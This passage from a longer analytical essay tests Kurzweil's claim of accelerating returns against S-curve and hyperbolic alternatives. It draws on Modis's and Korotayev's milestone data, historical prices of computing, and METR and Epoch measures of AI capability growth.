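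Modis's own population figures show that the argument also assumes the current S-curve is the last. An S-curve fitted to the twentieth century levels off at roughly 9 or 10 billion people, while one fitted to the last 2,000 years levels off at 1.75 trillion, with an uncertainty of 75% either way. Modis suggests that the modern S-curve might be one of several in a row, and cites a calculation that the Earth could support about a trillion people. If another S-curve can begin where the last one ended, the ceiling of the current one is a poor guide to how much growth remains.

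### Can a chain of S-curves continue indefinitely?

This is the main disagreement between Modis and Kurzweil, because both accept that a single technology follows an S-curve. In a reply printed with Modis's chapter, Kurzweil complains that Modis presents Kurzweil's own point as an objection to him. He also dismisses most of Modis's examples, such as car accidents and AIDS, because they aren't information technologies.

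A chain of S-curves can produce exponential, super-exponential or bounded growth. In the table, a technology starts at level 1, and each S-curve multiplies that level before the next one begins.

| Gains from successive S-curves | Time each takes | Level after 10 years | After 30 years | After 70 years | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10×, 10×, 10×, … | 10 years | 10 | 1,000 | 10 million | Exponential |
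| 10×, 3.2×, 1.8×, … | 10 years | 10 | 56 | 96 | Levels off at 100 |
| 10×, 10×, 10×, … | 10, 20, 40 years, … | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No ceiling, but ever slower |
| 10×, 100×, 10,000×, … | 10 years | 10 | 10 million | 10^127 | Double-exponential |
| 10×, 10×, 10×, … | 10, 5, 2.5 years, … | 10 | infinite | infinite | Hyperbolic, infinite at year 20 |

The chains of S-curves are identical for the first ten years. Growth is exponential only if each ceiling is a constant multiple of the previous one and each successor arrives on time. This is demanding because each technology must add more than the one before. With ceilings of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the final S-curve has to add 9,000, while the one before it added 900. If each technology added only as much as the one before, growth would follow a straight line.

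The slow periods between S-curves, which Modis raises in reply, matter less than he suggests. They slow the long-run trend only if they get longer or the gains get smaller. Suppose each technology's ceiling is ten times higher than the last, its midpoint comes ten years later, and it takes 4.4 years to climb from 10% to 90% of its ceiling. The sum of a long chain of such curves nearly doubles in the five years after each midpoint and rises more than fivefold in the next five, so it grows tenfold every decade despite the slow periods.

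His better argument is that the chain follows a larger S-curve, as it did when chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries and when Italy built its railways in three waves. But both examples had an obvious limit, since there are only so many stable elements and a country needs only so many railway lines. The comparison supports the idea that computing has a ceiling, but doesn't show that the ceiling is near. Kurzweil accepts that physics sets a ceiling, but in his reply he puts it trillions of times above the level of computing at the time.

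Modis also proposes a way to tell how far a chain of S-curves has progressed. In his model, successive curves last longest in the middle of the larger S-curve and get shorter towards its end. He applied this to Microsoft Windows, where XP had lasted longest before a successor appeared. Vista lasted 57% as long, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53% as long. He inferred that Windows technology was between 69% and 80% exhausted and would finish by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 went more than six years without a successor, longer than XP.

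Kurzweil interprets the shortening intervals between paradigms as acceleration, while Modis interprets the same evidence as exhaustion. The length of the intervals alone can't show who is right, because growth also depends on how much each new technology improves on the last.

Modis also attributes the upward curve in Kurzweil's price-performance charts to dividing one S-curve, the rising performance of processors, by another, their falling cost. If performance is growing at 20% a year and cost begins to fall along a downward S-curve whose rate of decline approaches 40%, the growth rate of the ratio rises from 20% towards 60%, with continuous compounding, and levels off there. It later falls when either curve approaches its limit. Growth can therefore be super-exponential for a period without any lasting acceleration.

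Vernor Vinge's reply, also printed with the chapter, raises a different problem for Modis. Vinge defines the Singularity as the creation of superhuman intelligence, so for him the critical question is how much computation and software that requires. An S-curve rules out infinite growth, which Kurzweil never predicted, but growth could still reach the level needed for superhuman intelligence before it flattens.

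### Three curves through the same milestones

Kurzweil's broadest evidence is a chart he calls "Countdown to Singularity". It shows how long ago major events happened, from the origin of life to modern computers, and how much time passed before the next one. The gaps shrink from billions of years to a few years. A companion chart uses a list compiled by Modis, who draws the opposite conclusion from the same dates.

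In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) took lists of turning points from scientific sources and looked for dates around which they clustered. The 302 events formed 28 clusters, which he called canonical milestones. They include the first stone tools 2.2 million years ago, the printing press, the transistor together with nuclear energy, and finally the internet in 1995.

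Modis has acknowledged weaknesses in these data. Only one list, the astronomer Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", covered the whole period with dates. The biochemist Paul Boyer supplied another without dates, and Modis added the dates himself. A third contained Modis's own guesses, and a fourth came from a biology professor's class assignment. Modis complains that Kurzweil counted an average of 13 of the lists as another list and then claimed 15 independent sources.

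To turn dates into a measure of change, Modis defined the importance of a milestone as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones are equally important, which gives

change = constant/(time until the next milestone)

So a milestone followed by another after 50 years counts as twice as much change as one followed by another after 100 years. The calculation uses only the events' dates.

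Modis plotted this change against milestone number, from 1 to 28, and fitted both an exponential and the bell-shaped curve that shows how fast an S-curve is rising. The bell-shaped curve, which peaked in the mid-1990s, fitted slightly better, but Modis calls this a weak argument. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise notes that the data could be the first half of an S-curve or a sequence leading to a singularity.

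Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, plotted the rate of milestones against calendar time instead. The best fit was a hyperbola:

milestones per year = 2.054/(2029 − year)

Korotayev criticizes Kurzweil for calling the pattern exponential when it is hyperbolic. But an exponential in milestone number, which Modis fits, is a hyperbola in calendar time, which Korotayev uses. In Modis's fit, each gap between milestones is about 2.1 times shorter than the one before. Gaps that shrink by a constant factor add up to a finite time, so infinitely many milestones fit before a fixed date, which Modis put at about 2022.

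Korotayev then fitted an equation to a list that the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled from entirely different sources, most of them Russian. The two lists have few entries in common between 400 million and 150,000 years ago. Even so, the equation was nearly the same, with a singularity in 2027 instead of 2029.

Korotayev doesn't expect a singularity at either date. He points to the doomsday equation for world population, which has the same form and gives a date of 2026. Population stopped following that equation about half a century before that date. He interprets the dates as roughly when acceleration gives way to a slowdown, and believes the slowdown has already begun. So although he and Modis fit different curves, they largely agree about the future.

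### Are recent events over-counted?

People remember more of the recent past than of the distant past, and Modis wrote that forgetting alone could explain the whole exponential pattern. He raised this objection himself after someone told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

A logarithmic chart can turn such forgetting into a straight line. Suppose somebody lists one important event for each halving of the distance to the present, such as 1,024, 512, 256 and 128 years ago. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the rate of events x years ago is 2/x, which is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Korotayev's equation is 2.054/x, with x measured in years before 2029. A historian in 1500 who chose events this way would get the same line, with the singularity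 near 1500.

Korotayev's close fit is less impressive for the same reason. His curve accounts for 99.9% of the variation, but the gaps between milestones range from decades to billions of years, so even large individual errors barely affect that figure. For example, the equation predicts a gap of about 1.1 million years between the first stone tools and the next milestone, but the gap in the list is 1.6 million years.

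Panov's independent list shows that the result doesn't depend on Modis's choices. But both men wrote shortly after 2000, so both could have over-counted recent events. Better memory of recent events can't explain all of the acceleration, because fossils show that single-celled life existed for billions of years before animals did. It could still explain much of the apparent acceleration in recent centuries, which is the part that matters for forecasts. Lists from encyclopaedias printed in 1800 or 1900 would test this directly. If the singularities fitted to them fall near the dates of printing, the pattern comes from over-counting recent events.

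In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of human milestones alone, Modis (2025) gives two reasons why forgotten events should not distort his forecasts. People should remember the most important events, and the forecasts depend mainly on the six milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any. These are reasonable answers to the problem of missing events, but people may still overrate recent ones. The second also means that about six points largely determine a curve with three adjustable numbers.

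### Innovations per head

The physicist Jonathan Huebner reached a different result in 2005 with a much longer list. He took more than 7,000 events from a published history of science and technology and divided the number in each decade by world population. The rate per head peaked in 1873 and then declined. Korotayev cites Huebner's article as part of the evidence for a slowdown.

Kurzweil replied that the list was arbitrary, so it did not measure innovation. The futurist John Smart argued that much innovation now happens inside machines, where people rarely notice it. Historians also need time to recognize which recent inventions matter, so Huebner's list may under-count the recent past, while Modis's may over-count it.

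Even if the list is sound, a fall in innovations per head doesn't mean that innovation slowed. The world had more than four times as many people in 2005 as in 1873, so the number of innovations a year could have doubled while the number per head halved. In Jones's model, innovations per head fall when ideas get harder to find, but technology can still grow exponentially. Huebner's result is therefore better evidence that research productivity is falling than that technology is nearing a limit.

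### Modis's reviews of his own forecasts

In 2012 Modis published the dates that each of his curves implied for future milestones. Checking those dates would test the curves more fairly than another fit to past data.

| Next milestones after the internet | Exponential | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2009 | 2033 |
| 2nd | 2015 | 2078 |
| 3rd | 2018 | 2146 |
| 4th | 2020 | 2270 |
| 5th | 2021 | 2515 |

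About twenty years after *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reported in an update that none of the milestones due by then on the exponential had appeared. The exponential also required a new milestone every six days by 2022. A critic could dispute Modis's report by counting the smartphone or gene editing as milestones, but even a generous count could not reach that rate. Korotayev's hyperbola would have required between five and six milestones from 1995 to late 2026. The simple runaway curves have failed, as both Korotayev and Modis expected.

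The S-curve predicted the next milestone better than the exponential did, though not well. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Complexity*, Modis (2023) accepted AI as that milestone and dated it to 2023, ten years earlier than his S-curve had predicted and 14 years later than the exponential had. He then fitted a new curve to 14 human milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. In the 2025 version, the curve peaks about 70% of the way from the internet to AI, or around 2015. The estimated peak is now about twenty years later than in the first analysis, as one would expect if the method tends to find a peak near the present.

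In 2023 Modis expected AI to add somewhat less complexity than the internet, but in 2025 he expected it to add slightly more. In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) places AI at the end of the maximum and expects another milestone around 2050, perhaps combining bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He expects change to be slower after that.

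The 2026 article supports the expected decline by comparing it to cream stirred into coffee, which is easy to describe before and after mixing and complex only in between. But human society receives new energy, unlike a cup of coffee left to itself, so the comparison gives little reason to expect a peak now. Modis also notes that the yearly increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before the peak of his complexity curve, and suggests that new people need that long to start contributing. This resembles Kremer's link between people and inventions, but shifting one bell-shaped curve until it matches another is weak evidence that one causes the other.

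Modis's own formula can't yet be used to measure how much change AI brings, because the result depends on when the next milestone arrives. The gap between the internet and AI was 28 years. If the next milestone comes in 2051, AI will have brought the same amount of change as the internet, which would match his curve. If it comes in 2030, AI will have brought four times as much, and the present-day peak in his curve will disappear.

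## Has the price of computing fallen faster and faster?

Kurzweil relies heavily on the price-performance of computers as evidence for his law because engineers can measure how many calculations a computer performs per second and what it costs, whereas nobody can measure the importance of a milestone. Computing got cheaper faster in the late twentieth century than in the early part of it, but the record since 2000 doesn't show the further acceleration that his formula requires.

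### Kurzweil's curve and his later data

In 2001, Kurzweil fitted a curve to the number of calculations per second that $1,000 could buy on twentieth-century machines. The curve's doubling time shrinks from 1.2 years in 2000 to 0.9 years in 2023, when $1,000 buys about 1.1 × 10^16 calculations per second, close to his estimate for one human brain.

Kurzweil's 2024 book has a new series of record-setting machines, from the Z2, which the German engineer Konrad Zuse built in 1939, to Google's TPU v5e, an AI chip from 2023. In a talk, Kurzweil put the start of the series at 0.0000007 calculations per second per dollar and Google's chip at 130 billion. His book reports an 11,200-fold improvement since 2005, which implies about 12 million calculations per second per dollar in 2005. The table compares these figures with the curve.

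| Year | Curve of 2001, per $1,000 | Later data, per $1,000 | Curve divided by data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 0.047 | 0.0007 | 67 |
| 2005 | 49 billion | 12 billion | 4 |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10^16 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 83 |

*Halfway to the Singularity* also puts the shortfall in 2023 at two orders of magnitude. Inflation explains a little of it. The new series is in 2023 dollars, and the curve is presumably in dollars from about 2000, which bought nearly 1.8 times as much. Correcting for that reduces the 2023 gap to about 47-fold.

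The curve assumes that computers after 2000 would do simple neural-network calculations, but that can't explain the gap, because Google's chip does calculations of this kind. Kurzweil has also cited a newer Nvidia chip that does half a trillion calculations per second per dollar, but the curve's value for 2024 is about 46 times higher.

A constant growth rate fits the new series better. Between 1939 and 2023, price-performance doubled about every 18 months. A straight line on a logarithmic scale through the first and last points misses the 2005 figure by a factor of only about two. The average doubling time was 18 months before 2005 and 16 months after, whereas on the curve it should have fallen from 20 months to 12.

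The choice of first machine affects this comparison because the Z2 was far below the curve. If the series had started on the curve in 1939, the doubling time before 2005 would have been 21 months, and the later doubling time of 16 months would look more like acceleration. Three points are too few to tell whether the rate rose slightly, but they do show that any rise was much smaller than Kurzweil's formula requires.

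### The break around the Second World War

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, Nordhaus (2007) compiled the price and speed of 253 devices, going back to clerks working by hand in 1850. He set the speed of manual calculation at 1, defined as adding two five-digit numbers in seven seconds or multiplying them in 80. He measured later machines with tests of arithmetic speed, and then with standard sets of programs. By 2006 the price of a calculation had fallen by a factor of seven trillion.

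Most of that fall came after a break in the trend, which Nordhaus dates to about 1944. The table gives his estimates of how fast the inflation-adjusted price fell in each period, alongside the halving time on Kurzweil's curve near the middle of that period.

| Period | Fall in price per year | Time for price to halve | Halving time on Kurzweil's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | under 1% | over 100 years | 4.1 years in 1900, 2.4 in 1945 |
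| 1945–1955 | 36% | 1.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 1955–1965 | 35% | 1.6 years | 2.0 years |
| 1965–1975 | 30% | 1.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 1975–1985 | 19% | 3.2 years | 1.5 years |
| 1985–1995 | 52% | 0.9 years | 1.4 years |
| 1995–2006 | 46% | 1.1 years | 1.2 years |

The price of computing began to fall faster around 1945 and again around 1985, but its fall slowed between those dates. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown. The price fell faster after 1980 than between 1945 and 1980, so the rate of decline did rise over the century, as Kurzweil claims. But it rose in two jumps, whereas a steadily strengthening feedback should have made the price fall a little faster each decade.

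The early data are too poor to establish how sudden the first jump was. Nordhaus had price and performance figures he considered reasonably reliable for only 12 technologies from before 1940, and estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. He also counts operating costs as well as the purchase price, which reduces the measured gain from a cheap calculator if a clerk still has to work it. Office machines of the time offered only a modest advantage. In a test published in 1909, the manufacturer Burroughs found that its adding machine made a clerk six times as fast. As late as 1946, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan by four contests to one.

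In his Turing Award lecture, *What Next?*, the computer scientist Jim Gray (1999) estimated that performance per dollar doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985 with transistors and other discrete electronics, and every year after 1985 with large integrated circuits. His rates rise in steps, like those of Nordhaus, and each step comes with a new kind of hardware.

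Gray's early rate is much slower than Kurzweil's, which was a doubling every three years between 1910 and 1950. Over those 40 years, Kurzweil's rate gives a 10,000-fold improvement, compared with about 50-fold at Gray's. Because the two estimates differ so much, the first half of the century is weak evidence for any particular curve, even though the apparent acceleration depends on it.

### Statistical tests of a constant rate

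In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011) tested more formally whether the rate was constant. They used six measures: the amount of data that fits in a given volume, the speed of a communication line, the number of calculations per second, and a cost-based version of each. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. To avoid tracking every machine ever sold, they kept only those that set a record.

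They fitted the equation

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ)

where y is performance, t is time, and α and β set the starting level and speed. This is the solution of dy/dt = β·y^(1 − λ), so 1 − λ corresponds to the exponent a in the growth equation dx/dt = x^a. If λ is zero, growth is exponential. If λ is negative, growth is hyperbolic, and the doubling time shrinks by the same amount each year until it reaches zero.

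For all six measures, λ was negative and statistically significant. The test allowed for errors that persist from one record to the next, which an ordinary straight-line fit ignores. Nagy and colleagues could therefore reject a constant rate over the whole period. They did not take the resulting singularities literally, and the dates were too uncertain to be useful.

Nagy and colleagues then compared the hyperbola with Kurzweil's double exponential and with two exponentials joined at a break. They scored each curve on its fit, with a penalty for each adjustable number. The joined exponentials scored better than the hyperbola on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola on four. The differences were too small to rank the curves.

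The result doesn't rule out the possibility that growth sped up once, decades ago, and has been constant since, because a test that includes the nineteenth century would still reject a constant rate. Nagy and colleagues reasonably object that a curve with one break gives no reason to expect that there won't be another, but the same uncertainty applies to using their result to predict further acceleration. They also warn that all their curves are fitted to past data, and that such fits are unreliable guides to the future. Kurzweil's formula has since failed a test on new data by a wide margin.

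These histories are also not fully independent. Gray and Nordhaus both used data from Moravec. According to AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015), so did the researchers who assembled the computing data that Nagy and colleagues analysed. Nordhaus added technical manuals from the US Army and several other sources, but the three histories still agree partly because they use the same machines and the same estimates of their speed.

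### The slowdown since the 2000s

AI Impacts compared four attempts to measure the long-run trend. Three of them show instructions per second per dollar improving tenfold about every five or six years since the 1940s, or doubling every 18 to 20 months. The pace was faster in the 1990s and 2000s, at tenfold about every four years. It was much slower between about 2011 and 2017, when the cheapest hardware was improving at a rate of tenfold every 10 to 16 years, or doubling every three to five years.

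That seems to contradict Kurzweil's 16-month doubling time over nearly the same years. The main reason is that his series changes from one type of chip to another. His 2005 figure is about what an ordinary personal computer offered, but graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once, were already far cheaper per calculation. Nvidia's GeForce 8800 GTX of 2006 cost $599 and could perform about 346 billion 32-bit operations per second. In 2023 dollars, that is about 380 million operations per second per dollar, more than 30 times Kurzweil's 2005 figure.

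AMD's RX 7600, a 2023 graphics card, cost $270 and could perform 21.5 trillion operations of the same kind per second, or about 80 billion per dollar. Price-performance rose about 210-fold between the two cards in sixteen and a half years, doubling every 2.1 years. Other estimates of the doubling time for recent graphics chips range from two to three years. So a large part of the 11,200-fold improvement since 2005 came from switching to a type of chip that was on sale by 2006.

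Kurzweil could reply that a new paradigm is supposed to take over when the old one slows. Graphics and AI chips took over when ordinary processors stopped improving quickly, and any estimate that follows a single type of chip will miss such a change. The slow decade from 1975 to 1985 supports him, because extrapolating from it would have missed the fastest decade on record. A slow period therefore doesn't prove that the long-run trend has ended. But as with any chain of S-curves, growth accelerates only if the next switch comes sooner or brings a larger gain.

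Each further step may also be harder to pay for. Nagy and colleagues cite the investor Steve Jurvetson's estimate that the cost of a chip factory doubles every three years. A more expensive factory can still be worth building if people buy enough additional computing as its price falls.

The different rates lead to very different forecasts. From a 2023 level of 1.3 × 10^14 calculations per second per $1,000, doubling every 16 months gives about 10^19 in 2045. Doubling every 2.1 years gives about 2 × 10^17, and the slow rate of the 2010s gives between 3 × 10^15 and 2 × 10^16. *Halfway to the Singularity* puts the upper limit at 10^19 and forecasts 10^15 to 10^16. Kurzweil's formula gives 2 × 10^24.

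### What counts as a calculation

All these figures depend on what researchers count. AI chips gain much of their speed from low precision, which means representing each number with fewer bits. An operation on 8-bit numbers needs much less circuitry than one on 32-bit numbers, and neural networks often work nearly as well at the lower precision. The table shows how the results vary with these choices for chips available in 2023. Google doesn't sell the TPU v5e, so the table uses the price implied by Kurzweil's figure.

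| Chip and precision | Operations per second | Price | Billions per second per dollar | Kurzweil's curve divided by this |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100, 32-bit | 67 trillion | $30,600 | 2.2 | 4,900 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090, 32-bit | 83 trillion | $1,600 | 52 | 210 |
| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 1,979 trillion | $30,600 | 65 | 170 |
| AMD RX 7600, 32-bit | 21.5 trillion | $270 | 80 | 140 |
| Google TPU v5e, 8-bit | 393 trillion | about $3,000 | 130 | 83 |
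| Nvidia RTX 4090, 8-bit | 661 trillion | $1,600 | 410 | 26 |

On the H100, a chip for data centres, a 32-bit operation costs 30 times as much as an 8-bit one. A series that switches from 32-bit to 8-bit operations partway through will therefore show a burst of progress, even if neither kind of operation got cheaper. Gray avoided part of this problem by multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each, which reduces the H100's advantage at 8 bits from 30-fold to about 7-fold. No choice in the table brings the result up to Kurzweil's curve.

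These are also peak speeds, which real programs seldom reach. The RTX 4090, a graphics card for games, looks much cheaper than the H100, yet companies that train large AI models pay for the H100 because it has more and faster memory and connects better to other chips, so its calculations spend less time waiting for data.

Rental prices can give yet another answer. Suppose a chip costs $3,000 to buy and $1 an hour to rent. Three years of continuous rental would cost over $26,000, nearly nine times the purchase price, because the rent also pays for electricity, networking, buildings, staff and profit. To turn a rental price into a purchase price, a researcher has to guess how long the chip will last, how much of the time customers will use it and how much profit the owner makes.

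### Chips, computers and official prices

The price of a whole computer usually falls more slowly than the price of its processor. In late 2005 an Intel Pentium 4 cost $218, and the Dell computer that contained it cost $809. Nordhaus points out that the other $591 paid for disk drives, software, assembly and other things that don't get cheaper as fast as computation.

A supercomputer can cost far more than you would expect from its processors. IBM's Blue Horizon had a list price of $50 million in 2002. At that price, each calculation cost about 34 times as much as on a 2004 Dell personal computer.

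Official price indexes follow whole computers and adjust for quality using the hedonic method, which values features such as memory and clock speed. Nordhaus instead measures how fast a computer completes a set of tasks. The two approaches give very different results for the 1990s and early 2000s.

| Price index, after inflation | Period | Time for price to halve |
|---|---|---|
| US government, computers and accessories | 1990–2004 | 3.9 years |
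| US government, personal computers | 1990–2004 | 2.4 years |
| Nordhaus, computing power | 1990–2002 | 1.2 years |

Kurzweil and the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi also disagreed over the choice of measure in 2003, when Tuomi disputed Kurzweil's claim that the history of computing showed exponential growth. An index for whole computers better measures what buyers get for their money, but Kurzweil's claim is about the price of calculations, so a measure of performance is the fairer test of it.

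The estimated rate of improvement also depends on how performance is measured. Nordhaus compared two standard tests on the same 30 personal computers, sold over 11 months in 1998 and 1999. The tests ranked the machines in nearly the same order, but performance per dollar improved at 38% a year on one and 24% on the other, with continuous compounding, and he never found out why. The problem seems smaller over long periods. In his test of plain additions and multiplications, a modern computer was 470 billion times as powerful as manual calculation, compared with 410 billion times in the index he had built by linking many tests together.

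Shortages can reverse the trend for a time. Memory prices rose sharply in late 2025 as demand from AI data centres exceeded supply, and the shortage lasted into 2026. A measure based only on the speed and price of processors does not capture this. If memory makes up a quarter of a computer's cost and its price triples, the computer costs 50% more. If price-performance doubles every 2.1 years, that increase cancels more than a year of progress.

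### The price of a finished task

The price of a computing task can fall faster than the price of a calculation because programmers find methods that need fewer calculations. Gray reports that the price-performance of sorting data doubled every year between 1985 and 1999. He attributes this kind of progress to yearly improvements of 60% in hardware and 40% in software. With the hardware improvements alone, doubling would have taken nearly 18 months.

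The price of AI at a fixed level of ability falls when chips get cheaper and when a smaller model can do what only a larger one could do before. It also falls when competition forces companies to accept smaller profits, which is not technical progress. Estimates can also differ widely because the price of passing a particular test may fall sharply once developers train small models for it, while the price of other tasks hardly changes.

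The total amount of computing grows with spending as well as with price-performance. *Halfway to the Singularity* cites estimates by the researchers Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that the world's computing capacity grew 42-fold between 1986 and 1993, 81-fold between 1993 and 2000, and 130-fold between 2000 and 2007. The doubling time fell from 16 months to 12. This acceleration fits Kurzweil's idea that success attracts resources, but a growing number of machines can produce it even if the price of computing doesn't fall any faster.

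### How Kurzweil's dated predictions turned out

In 1999 Kurzweil published many predictions for 2009 and 2019, and volunteers from the web forum LessWrong later graded them. *Halfway to the Singularity* reports the results.

| Predictions for | Year of grading | Number graded | True | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2012 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| 2019 | 2020 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

The volunteers found most of the remaining predictions too vague to judge. Many of the predictions for 2009 were specific. For example, Kurzweil predicted that people would buy most books, music and games in digital form, and that spinning disks would be disappearing. Getting more than 40% of such claims right ten years ahead is impressive. The result for 2019 is much weaker. Many of the predictions for 2009 that were false in 2012 had come true by 2020, so Kurzweil was often right about the direction of change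 but expected it too soon.

Kurzweil's predictions about hardware show the same pattern. In 2001 he expected IBM's Blue Gene to reach 10^15 calculations per second by 2005, but the fastest machine in November 2006, a version of Blue Gene, reached 2.8 × 10^14. He expected a supercomputer to match his estimate for the brain, 2 × 10^16, by 2010, and one passed that speed on the standard test in 2013. He expected personal computers to do so around 2020. The RTX 4090, a graphics card released in 2022, reaches about a thirtieth of that speed even at 8-bit precision. If speed doubles every 2.1 years, a card of that class would reach his estimate around 2033.

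## Are AI abilities growing exponentially, faster, or along an S-curve?

Kurzweil expects cheap computing to produce machines that can do what people do. Unlike computing speed, AI ability has no natural unit, so the shape of its growth depends partly on how researchers measure it. On the two best-known general measures, AI has improved faster since 2024 than before. Neither measure yet shows whether the rate of improvement is still rising.

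### How the measure decides the shape

Benchmarks, the standard tests of AI, usually report the percentage of tasks a model gets right. Scores can't exceed 100%, so they eventually level off however fast the models improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months, after which the best models score too close to the top for the test to tell them apart. A flattening score is therefore weak evidence that AI progress is slowing.

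A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. It has no ceiling. An index that combines many benchmarks has none either, but its scale is arbitrary. All three can describe the same progress. Suppose a model with a 50% time horizon of h attempts a task that takes people a time t, and that

probability of success = 1/(1 + t/h)

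The table shows what happens if h doubles every year. The index goes up by one point with each doubling.

| Year | Time horizon | Index | Score on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.75 minutes | 0 | 6% |
| 2 | 15 minutes | 2 | 20% |
| 4 | 1 hour | 4 | 50% |
| 6 | 4 hours | 6 | 80% |
| 8 | 16 hours | 8 | 94% |

The horizon grows exponentially, the index rises in a straight line, and the score follows an S-curve.

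Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, doubts that any of these scales measures ability itself. The horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was 293 minutes, and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, was 719. If horizons measured the amount of ability, this one upgrade would have added more than all earlier progress in AI. The example shows that a doubled horizon need not mean doubled ability, but it doesn't refute exponential growth in horizons, because any quantity that more than doubles gains more in that step than in its whole earlier history. Lewis suggests that the time people need for a task grows exponentially with its difficulty, in which case steady gains in ability would make horizons grow exponentially.

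### How METR measures time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). By January 2026 its test had 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as each task's length, using estimates where it has no reliable times. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and a program scores the results. METR fits a logistic curve for the model's chance of success against task length, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

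A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can't necessarily do every two-hour job, because METR's tasks have clear answers that a program can check, and the people it times know no more about a project than a new freelancer would. In a January 2026 note on the limitations of time horizons, METR's Thomas Kwa reports that horizons are similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight.

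The horizon also depends on the required success rate. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that 80% horizons had been doubling as fast as 50% horizons but were about a quarter as long. The gap has since widened. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists 50% horizons of 5.9 hours for GPT-5.2 (December 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026), but 80% horizons of only 66 and 70 minutes. The margins of error are wide enough to hide a real gain in the 80% horizon.

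### Doubling times since 2019

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) repeated the calculation with more tasks.

| Models released | Doubling time, 170 tasks | Doubling time, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
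| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the first row uses their old results in both columns.

Later starting dates give shorter doubling times. Either steady acceleration or a single change of pace around 2024 would produce this pattern. The choice of tasks also affects the doubling time. The new set of tasks cut the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, because it lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%.

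In 2026 the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure well. METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. Even for Opus 4.5, Kwa could not say whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. *You're gonna need a bigger boat* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly better. With data this imprecise, researchers can detect a large change in the growth rate but not a gradual one.

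*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reports new measurements from a test with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or tenfold a year. That is far above the original trend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR researcher calculated that at the 2019–2025 pace, the horizon would be somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026.

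However, a doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR had found for models since 2024. The comparison is rough because the tasks and periods differ, but it gives no evidence that the doubling time has shrunk further.

The exponential trend is best established for work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), Naam uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to argue that time horizons are much shorter on real work than on METR's tasks. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and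 October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. Four months is a short record, and employees may give better models harder work, which would hide some of the improvement. Still, his evidence is a reason not to assume that horizons on messy work grow at the same rate as those on METR's tasks.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the change of pace in 2024

The research group Epoch AI combines about 50 benchmarks into one index, using the method of Ho and colleagues. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a number a that sets how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

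score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values that best match all known scores. Two models can then be compared even if they were never given the same test, much as chess ratings compare players who have never met. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Lewis notes that GPT-5 scored 2.7 on an earlier scale. Because the choice of scale changes the scores, only differences between them are meaningful.

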